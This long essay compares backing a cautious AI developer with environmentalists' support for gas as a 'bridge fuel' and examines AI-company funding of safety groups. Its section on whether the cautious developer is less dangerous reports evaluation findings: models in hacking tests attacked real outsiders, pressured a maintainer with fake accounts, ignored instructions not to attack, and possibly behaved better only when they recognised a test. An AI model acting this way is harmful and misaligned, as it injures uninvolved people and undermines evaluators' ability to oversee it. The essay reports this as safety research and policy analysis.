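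Critics also think safety advocates make the business respectable. If people who take catastrophe seriously are willing to work for a developer, politicians may conclude that the danger is under control. The risk is greater if the advocates also take the developer's money. Anti-drilling groups made a similar complaint about the Environmental Defense Fund in 2013, asking the public not to assume that it spoke for environmentalists when it partnered with gas companies.

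Much of the disagreement stems from how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks that with the right choices companies can make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, thinks doing so would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). It matters a great deal which company is in front if Amodei is right, but the differences between companies matter much less if Lifland is, because then none of them is careful enough.

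Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström, who wants to stop the car, had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85.

### Other comparisons with environmentalism

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander noted how odd it is that people who build AI and people who worry about it belong to one community, when oil companies and environmentalists don't, and gave several reasons why this might be for the best. Jeffrey Heninger replied in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* that the two AI groups are close because both hope for a technological utopia and expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to bring it about. They disagree mainly about how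 hard it will be to make AGI safe.

Heninger divides environmentalists into three kinds. Some want less economic activity. Others want plenty of energy, but not from fossil fuels. "Clean fossil fuel environmentalists" accept fossil fuels and try to make them less harmful, for example by switching from coal to gas. He thinks AI safety researchers resemble this third kind. He would like more people who want progress but refuse to treat AGI as inevitable.

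The Sierra Club's history doesn't fit neatly into Heninger's categories. Carl Pope ranked renewables first and gas second, so he promoted gas while sharing the aims of people who wanted to stop using fossil fuels. Some of Anthropic's supporters are in the same position. They would prefer that nobody built superintelligence for decades, but they back Anthropic because they don't expect that to happen. The bridge argument fits these reluctant supporters better than Heninger's comparison, which fits people who want AGI soon and safely.

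Two other comparisons are about tactics. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger advises AI safety advocates to make allies in both political parties, because environmentalists lost support for their laws by relying on one party. He also warns against learning too much from a single movement. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner's essay, argues that a crisis rarely changes policy unless a movement keeps up the pressure afterwards. Neither discusses supporting a particular company, so neither shows whether the four premises of the bridge argument apply to AI.

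### Is the cautious developer less dangerous?

The first premise in the case for gas was that it did less harm than coal, which depended on how much methane leaked. Some of the best evidence about AI models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them, and not all of it favours Anthropic.

In July 2026, AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was their standard practice, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and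 created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI then tested whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each model began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and could try to attack an outsider instead of the permitted target.

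| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The company usually considered the most careful made the model that attacked most often. Among the models that AISI tested alongside Mythos 5 or after it, the same company also made three of the four that attacked least. So a supporter can't infer much about a model from who made it. Even the comparison between Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra is uncertain, because Astra's output described the results it was getting as fabricated in 89 percent of its runs, and it might behave differently if it took them to be real.

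The newer Claude models look much safer, and Anthropic may well have improved them. But they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising a test.

Methane researchers could avoid a milder version of this problem by measuring from downwind or from aircraft without warning. It is harder to hide a test from a model that checks its surroundings for signs of one, and models will probably detect more of these signs as they become more capable.

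Asking a model what it would do doesn't solve the problem either. Järviniemi and colleagues re-created the July incident in simulation and added evidence that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run they observed. When they added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

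Searching records of what models have already done is a closer counterpart to an aerial survey. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. It then searched 481 million and found no others as serious. This is more than Chesapeake is known to have published about its wells, but Anthropic was searching its own records, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the larger search flagged.

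AI also has no measure like global warming potential that could combine a tendency to attack strangers during hacking tests, a company's security against theft and its willingness to delay a product into one figure for danger. Anthropic may be the safest developer, and its disclosures and requests for regulation are some evidence that it is. But the displacement test requires knowing how dangerous Anthropic is relative to its rivals, and nobody can say whether it is half as dangerous or 95 percent as dangerous.

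### Does its growth replace rivals' work or add to it?

To pass the displacement test, Anthropic would have to take more than half of its growth away from its rivals if it were half as dangerous as they are, and more than 90 percent if it were 90 percent as dangerous.

There seems to be no good estimate of what share of Anthropic's new customers switched from another AI developer. Demand for AI is growing quickly, and a new customer may not have switched from anyone. Serving such a customer looks more like building a gas plant for a new data centre than building one to replace coal.

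The share probably also varies by resource. A researcher who joins Anthropic can't also work for OpenAI, so displacement is high until OpenAI hires someone else. Displacement is also high for advanced chips while they are scarce, though in the long run more orders lead manufacturers to make more. For ideas the share may even be negative, because if Anthropic finds a way to make models more capable, rivals that copy it produce more as a result.

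Amodei's argument relies on changing how other companies behave, not on displacing them. He says the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The gas formula has no term for influence on competitors, because building a gas plant doesn't make the coal plant next door cleaner.

A made-up example shows how much influence this would take. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A fourth company, half as risky as the others, raises it to about 31 percent if nothing else changes. To bring the total back down to 27 percent, the newcomer has to reduce each rival's chance from 10 percent to about 8.4 percent. A company that set good norms might achieve this fairly modest improvement. But if competition from the newcomer made its rivals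 hurry, their chances would go up instead.

Some evidence suggests that rivals copy Anthropic. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar ones. The British government deserves part of the credit, because it had asked the leading companies for such policies before a summit that autumn. Amodei also points out that a White House accord has since advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic adopted first. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it.

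Supporters could try to gain more influence while accelerating AI development less. Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and Mowshowitz makes the same point against him. A company in second place could set an example, though it might find it harder to attract researchers and investors.

Amodei does use a displacement argument about countries. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American pause lasted longer than that, Chinese companies might take the lead. Lifland accepts the danger but would still pause at once and use the pause to show China that the United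 States was serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible.

### Can rules bind it?

The case for gas as a bridge fuel depended on regulators limiting the harms of drilling. At Anthropic, most of the limits are still voluntary. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

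The delay is a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it seems to do little to slow the field. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues the rest of its research in the meantime. The delay could still be worthwhile for the security it provides, which this estimate doesn't measure. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

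Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay AI that fully automates such research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The effect is larger than the six-week delay's because the wait applies to one model after another. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That paper also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently support Lifland's estimates.

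Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment. He wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the wait. On Lifland's figures, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of office work by about three and a half to five months. In September Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His proposals so far fall well short of that, unless the agency extends the wait a great deal.

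A company can also abandon a voluntary limit. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define each new level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. It revised that promise in October 2024, and in May 2025 it released a model under its third level without having publicly defined the fourth. Competition makes such promises hard to keep. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), acknowledging that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic now has public shareholders to answer to as well. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the CEO's essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

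Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed, but its demands have become stricter. In 2024 it opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California bill on AI catastrophes, partly because the state could have penalised a developer before any harm occurred. It gave the amended bill cautious support, but the governor vetoed it. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. Lifland, who disagrees with him about much else, supports this.

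If Congress passed such a law, it would bind careless companies as well as careful ones, which no voluntary promise can do. But the federal methane rules changed with almost every president, and an AI law that left much to an agency's judgement could be just as unstable. Amodei wants states to be free to go further than Congress, which would offer some protection, as it has for methane in Colorado.

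### What is it a bridge to?

Supporters of gas could call it a bridge to wind and solar power, which already existed and generated electricity just as coal plants did, whereas Anthropic's supporters have no destination as definite to point to.

Amodei wants to build more powerful AI safely, and he hopes that it will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and make the world much richer. In this picture, the careful developer's models are a bridge to stronger models, not to a different technology that replaces them, much as Podesta and Wirth counted gas among the fuels of the economy after the transition. People have to learn how to control the models in time, and it is difficult to say when they will know enough. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but it is hard to know what evidence would persuade a company whose whole business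 depends on the opposite belief.

The AI Futures Project has a different goal. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its proposal to slow research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, when the world might be ready for it. A cautious developer could help, for instance by showing that outside evaluators can work inside an AI company. But the plan depends on governments agreeing to it, so its supporters should judge Anthropic mostly by whether it makes such an agreement more likely.

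Heninger's proposal is the closest equivalent to wind and solar. He suggests listing what people want from AGI, such as cures for disease, abundant energy or longer lives, and asking whether they could pursue each one directly. This might work for some of these goals. But few AI customers would regard a medical laboratory as a substitute, because it can't do most of what they buy AI for, whereas a wind farm can supply the same grid as a coal plant.

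Lock-in also works differently with AI. Gas plants last for decades, while AI models become obsolete within months. But each model helps to build the next, and Amodei says this has made progress drastically faster since the summer of 2026. A supporter who expects to reconsider in five years, as the Sierra Club did with gas, may find that the important decisions have already been made.

### Where the comparison breaks down

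Unlike a fuel, a company can change its conduct. Burning a tonne of methane releases the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, so supporters of gas could at least rely on that figure. Anthropic could become more or less careful within a year, as its leaders, shareholders and competitors change. Its supporters have more to gain than the Sierra Club had, because they might persuade the company to improve. But their judgement of the company also goes out of date, and a favourable judgement may help the company long after it has stopped being true.

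*Notes from the other existential risk* points out another difference. Climate change has billions of emitters, whereas only a handful of AI developers and perhaps one or two dozen governments matter so far. That could make an agreement on AI easier to reach than any climate treaty. But people hope that AI might cure cancer, a hope they never had for fossil fuels, and this makes restraint harder to defend. One reader replied to Heninger that billions of people would have died if the world had suddenly given up fossil fuels, but that the world did not yet depend on AI in the same way. Its dependence grows each year as companies and governments build AI into their work.

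The most serious difference is the kind of harm. Carbon dioxide does its damage gradually, so every tonne avoided helps a little, and it makes sense to weigh the harm from gas against the harm from the coal it replaces. The harm that AI safety advocates fear most could come as a single event that nobody can undo. A developer might have a better record than its rivals on every ordinary measure and still cause such an event. Gas companies could repair leaks once scientists had found them, and the methane would not stay in the air for long, but someone who supported the wrong AI developer might learn of the mistake too late to correct it.

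## How does AI developers' money reach safety groups today?

Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and Anthropic's founders and staff have promised far more to charity. Some of that money will probably go to groups that test or criticise AI developers. AI safety advocates may therefore soon face the choice that the Sierra Club's leaders faced in 2007, with much larger sums on offer.

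### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a new advocacy group led by Republican and Democratic strategists. The group wants developers of the most powerful models to disclose more about the risks. It also supports limits on AI chip exports and opposes any federal law that would override state AI laws without putting stronger safeguards in their place. Anthropic wrote that these policies were not for its own benefit, since they meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

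Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February. Three weeks later, Anthropic gave a second $20 million (Anthropic, 2026), bringing its two gifts to at most 40 percent of the group's total by then.

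According to the July announcement, Public First Action may use both gifts only for public education and policy work, and not to influence the election of any candidate. The February announcement doesn't mention this condition. The condition matters because the group is tied to three political action committees, which spend money on elections. In February the press had understood the gift differently, with Bloomberg Law running the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

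The condition probably achieves less than it seems to. If Anthropic pays for the group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Anthropic's $40 million could therefore have helped to pay for campaign advertisements, even if none of it was spent on them directly. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which is critical of the industry's political spending, counts Anthropic among the companies and executives who together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the midterm elections.

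Like the Sierra Club, Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt group that can spend on politics without publicly naming its donors. Money spent this way is called "dark money." People know about Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic announced them. Public First Action doesn't have to say who gave the other $60 million or more, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from people who own Anthropic shares.

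### Leading the Future

Public First Action's main opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise unlimited sums to spend on elections but may not give to candidates). The network favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). By February the network had raised more than $125 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*.

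Leading the Future is a super PAC, not a safety group, but safety advocates cite it as a large part of their reason for accepting a developer's money. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so its funding is easier to trace than Public First Action's. The same rule made public a $1 million gift from Dario Amodei to an opposing super PAC. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the gift in July. His money can be spent on elections, unlike Anthropic's own gifts.

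The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted that the two networks spent $50.7 million across the primaries, more than 40 percent of it on Bores's race.

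Neither side's money has achieved much. Stan reports that most of the Republicans either network backed in November's closest races lost. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Anthropic's flotation and the pledges

Anthropic's founders and staff have promised much larger sums to charity. The company first sold shares to the public on 18 November, at $83 each. It raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

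Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, which are together worth $112 billion at the offer price. Its filing for the share sale calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could enforce them. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

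Anthropic's founders can also give away nearly all their shares without losing control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders own holds a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. As Sataua (2026) notes in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, founders need to keep only 2 percent of their ordinary shares to retain a say in how that company votes. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint most of the board.

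The employees' gifts are likely to arrive sooner. About half the staff take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at a share price of about $95, employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring another $53 billion from the company. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Some already have cash, because in February Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares privately.

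Other shareholders bear the cost of the matching. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that this cost already appears as an expense in Anthropic's accounts. A Chesapeake shareholder complained about a similar cost in 2012.

Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. The company owns the fund outright, so a grant from it would be a grant from Anthropic. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the fund, rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. Its main example of a possible use is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it says that Anthropic does its AI safety research inside the company. The fund may therefore matter little to safety groups, though the announcement doesn't rule out paying for their research.

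Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that charities for the world's poor and for wild animals were preparing for a share of it. Even a small fraction would be a lot for a small field. One percent of the employees' pledges and the matching shares would have been worth about $700 million on 23 November, almost nine times what Public First Action had raised by the end of June.

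### Funders with ties to Anthropic

Many AI safety groups already rely on Coefficient Giving, a funder with links to Anthropic. Coefficient, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good. Coefficient has said that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety.

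Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The nonprofit's name is not public. But if it still holds the shares, the amount it can give away depends on how well Anthropic does.

Some of the ties between AI developers and safety funders are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy, the company confirmed to Mathews and Goldman (2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. Carlsmith (2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*) made the same move that autumn. At Open Philanthropy he had led a team that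 investigated the beliefs behind its choice of causes, particularly about AI, and at Anthropic he was to help design Claude's character. He wrote that he spoke only for himself, but he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before he published it.

People in a field this small naturally move between the few places that do the work, and neither move suggests that anyone acted improperly. But these close ties could affect grants even if no money changes hands, because a grant-maker may hesitate to fund an attack on a company where friends work or where he might like to work. Anthropic's donors and the groups they might fund often know each other well and agree about a great deal, whereas Carl Pope and Aubrey McClendon began as strangers with a common enemy.

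The funders Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation also sought Anthropic shares when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*.

### Will the money favour groups that suit Anthropic?

The usual worry about these donors is that they will favor groups that share their views. Karnofsky has argued for approaches that help companies do "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", as quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A donor who agrees with him will fund groups that test models, do technical research or draft rules that a developer could accept, but is unlikely to fund PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. After some years, the groups that test models would have large staffs and PauseAI would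 still have a small one.

Shared advisers could strengthen the effect. New donors with demanding jobs tend to rely on experts to choose grants for them, and the experts available are mostly Coefficient and a few similar organisations. In October 2025 Coefficient published an appeal for other funders to "correct our blind spots", which they can hardly do if they give Coefficient their money to distribute.

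The donors' motives can be entirely sincere. They can also be mixed, since anyone who still holds Anthropic shares loses money if a campaign to restrain the company succeeds. Transformer quotes a commenter on a forum for effective altruists who expects donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". (Coefficient is Transformer's own main funder, as the article discloses.)

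One reply is that employees disagree with one another and with their employers. There is good evidence of this at OpenAI, whose president helped fund Leading the Future. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff who gave to political candidates mostly took Anthropic's side on regulation. Anthropic's staff surely disagree about many things too, but for selection to matter, they only need to lean one way on average. They probably do, because someone who thinks that building frontier models is indefensible is unlikely to have taken a job there.

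Safety groups also have other sources of money. Governments fund some of the work, as the UK does with its AI Security Institute, and most of what Public First Action had raised by June came from donors other than Anthropic. This is the most reassuring reply for now, but it could soon stop being true. If even a few percent of the employees' gifts went to AI safety, that money could exceed most other sources, some of which have ties to Anthropic themselves.

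The third reply is that refusing the money would leave donors like Leading the Future's unopposed. The Club's coal campaigners could have made a similar argument in 2007, when the large foundations would not pay to fight every proposed plant. The reply is stronger for lobbying groups than for organisations that test models. A lobbying group that needs to match a $125 million opponent has an obvious use for $40 million, although the midterms suggest that both sides overestimated what such sums can buy. An organisation that tests models has no such opponent, and much of its value depends on people believing its results.

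Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that companies would find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless something held the whole industry to account. But he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees used their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone.

### Have groups with Anthropic's money criticised it?

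The prospect of donations has not silenced the field as a whole, and plenty of people in AI safety criticise Anthropic openly. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the movement that helped to create it. After a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the bill would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing.

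Criticism from groups that have taken the money is harder to find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, has questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, but it refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. The leaked bill was a more direct test for Public First Action, because the group opposes overriding state laws unless Congress replaces them with something stronger. In statements to Axios and Stan, its leaders attacked only the "anti-regulatory" part of the industry. That is weak evidence that they avoid criticizing Anthropic, since both articles were about elections and not about Anthropic's bill.

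Groups without money already complain about selection. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But Coefficient may think that PauseAI's strategy won't work, and a rejected applicant is not the best judge of why it was rejected. Better evidence should come after next spring, when employees can give away more of their shares. If groups that call for binding limits on developers then grow much more slowly than the rest, that will suggest selection but not prove it.

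### How the gifts compare with Chesapeake's

The table compares each channel with Chesapeake's gifts to the Sierra Club on five points.

| Channel | Secrecy | Size against the recipient's budget | Donor's gain from the work | Limits on use | Does the recipient judge the donor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesapeake to the Sierra Club | Secret until 2012 | About 7% of the Club's yearly budget | Large and direct | Coal campaign only | Yes, on gas drilling |
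| Anthropic to Public First Action | Announced at once | Up to 40% of funds raised by July 2026 | Indirect and uncertain | No election spending | In part, by seeking rules that would bind it |
| Donors to Leading the Future | Named in public filings | Two investors gave up to 40% of the total | Direct, through lighter rules | Few | No |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Individual gifts can be anonymous | Unknown, but could exceed some groups' whole budgets | Depends on the group and on shares kept | Charitable purposes | Some recipients would |
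| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Fund announced, no grants yet | Unknown | Mainly reputation | No lobbying or politics | Possibly |
| Coefficient Giving | Holder of the Anthropic stake not named | A large share of the whole field's money | None for its founders personally, they say | Vary by grant | Some recipients judge Anthropic |

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action seem much more open than Chesapeake's were. A legislator who hears from the group can find out within a minute that an AI company helps fund it, whereas nobody who heard Pope praise gas in 2009 could have found out about McClendon's money.

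Anthropic's donations to Public First Action look worse than Chesapeake's to the Sierra Club when measured against the recipient's budget. Chesapeake gave roughly $8 million a year, a small part of the Club's budget but a much larger part of its coal campaign's. The Club could survive losing that money. Public First Action would lose a far bigger share of its income if Anthropic stopped giving, and it has no membership like the Club's 700,000 to help replace it.

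What Anthropic gains is debatable. The Sierra Club's coal campaign helped Chesapeake and put no new burden on it, whereas the rules that Public First Action wants would burden Anthropic along with its rivals, which is some evidence of good faith. But Anthropic may already meet many of those rules, in which case they would burden a less careful competitor more. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from two measures it called for in its July announcement: tighter controls on chips for China and action against "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. A policy can benefit both the public and the donor, as closing coal plants did.

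Gifts from the founders and staff are harder to see. Most of the Sierra Club's Chesapeake money came from McClendon himself, and Anthropic's flotation will lead to many more private gifts from wealthy individuals. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which let donors put in shares now, take the tax deduction and choose the charities later. The charity may not learn who gave the money, and the public usually won't. That protects the charity to some extent, because it can't try to please a donor it doesn't know. But a group could also get most of its budget from Anthropic's staff without outsiders being able to tell.

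The last column of the table matters most for groups that test AI models. The Sierra Club took gas money to fight coal, and the damage came from its slowness to speak out about gas. An evaluator's whole job is to judge developers, so it has no separate target like coal to work on. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy's latest version, has noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

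## What rules would have protected the Sierra Club, and would they work for AI safety groups?

An AI safety group that wants to avoid the Sierra Club's mistakes could adopt any of six rules:

1. Refuse money from any company it is trying to change.
2. Tell members and the public about large gifts.
3. Limit how much of the budget comes from one donor.
4. Praise particular acts or policies, not the company.
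5. Decide in advance which measurements would end its support.
6. Let members, and communities who bear the harm, disagree in public.

The first would have done most to protect the Club's independence, but it is also the most expensive.

### Refusing the money

Michael Brune told TIME that "the first rule of advocacy" is not to take money from companies you are trying to change. But in the spring of 2007 Carl Pope could truthfully have said that the Club was trying to change coal companies and had no campaign against gas drillers. Brune's rule would have applied only once someone proposed such a campaign, and by then Beyond Coal already depended on a driller's money.

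The Environmental Defense Fund has a better test. EDF's *Cause marketing and fundraising requests* bars the group from taking money from any company that is a "potential beneficiary of advocacy measures" it is promoting. This test would have excluded Chesapeake from the start, because the company stood to gain from a campaign against coal plants. But the test is strict, and could also have excluded the solar industry leaders who helped pay for Beyond Coal's first lawyers, since they stood to gain from the campaign too.

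Under its *Corporate giving policy*, EDF also takes no American gifts from companies it works with. But these rules cover corporations and the foundations they control, and most of the Chesapeake money came from Aubrey McClendon himself. GEM Wiki's *Environmental Defence*, a critical profile, accuses EDF of seeking money from the employees, directors and investors of its corporate partners. EDF can refuse any gift that creates a conflict of interest, but it decides case by case.

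The Sierra Club's *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2020) closes that gap by counting an executive's gift as corporate if it appears to come from the company or "will significantly benefit the business in question". The Club refuses gifts from major polluters, and a committee must approve any gift of $1 million or more before the Club accepts it. Under these rules, the Club would very likely have refused McClendon's first $5 million.

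The purpose of the rule is to protect the Club's judgement, and a gift from a coffee chain is unlikely to affect its view of fracking. So a writer for TriplePundit went too far in 2012 in objecting that an honest rule would have to cover "either everyone or no one", because almost every large company does something the Club opposes. Still, a group that works on forests, water, energy and consumer goods needs a long list of forbidden donors. An AI safety group can manage with a short one, since there are only a handful of frontier developers.

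There is a serious argument for taking the gas money, though not for hiding it. Refusing it would have cost the Club about $8 million a year when delaying coal plants mattered most. The large foundations had already declined to pay for the whole campaign, and Michael Bloomberg's gift was four years away. Without the gas money, some plants that the campaign delayed until the recession might have been built.

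METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts through donor-advised funds, which many employees will use. METR used to be less strict. In an earlier fundraising appeal, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from AI companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding.

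The stricter rule bars METR from what may soon be the largest source of money in its field. Barnes said in the same appeal that METR competes for staff with the developers, where pay was "skyrocketing", so a shortage of money limits how many researchers it can employ. METR relies on a wide range of other donors, including foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street.

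METR also relies on AI companies for large amounts of free use of their models, and sometimes for access to unreleased models. In a comment on why people hold back from criticising AI companies, Barnes put confidentiality agreements first and the companies' informal power second. A company can, for example, become less keen to collaborate on research. An evaluator that refuses every donation is still exposed to this pressure.

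### Telling members and the public

A disclosure rule might have prevented the gifts, because McClendon wanted to stay anonymous. If he had agreed to let the Club name him, Pope could still have toured the country with him, but their audiences and the activists in New York would have known about the money.

The Club hasn't adopted this rule. Its policy requires staff to report large gifts to the board, not to members, and directors receive a list every quarter. If an individual donor wants anonymity, an officer gives the name orally to the board's executive committee and to any other director who asks. People who learn the names are expected to sign a confidentiality agreement. The policy is also inconsistent, since it now bans anonymous gifts from companies but sets out how a committee should review them.

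Under these procedures, the whole board would have known about Chesapeake's gifts in 2007, and someone might have objected. But a volunteer on the Beyond Coal team could still have worked for years without learning who was funding the campaign.

Disclosing donors can hurt a group's credibility, as happened when the Environmental Working Group disclosed its money from trial lawyers. It can also deter donors who have good reasons for privacy. An engineer at OpenAI may not want her managers to know that she funds a group that attacks the company, and a rule requiring groups to name every large donor could drive away employees most critical of their employers.

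A group could deal with this by reporting each year what share of its income came from the staff, founders and investors of each frontier developer, without naming individual donors. Readers could then see how much the group depended on any one company. METR names many of its donors but not all, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the subjects it sorts into six levels of secrecy.

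The group would have to ask donors where they work, and some gifts would arrive through funds that don't pass on the donor's name. The Sierra Club puts gifts from donors it can't identify in a separate category, and staff should record their efforts to identify them. An AI group could publish the total for that category too.

### Capping one donor's share

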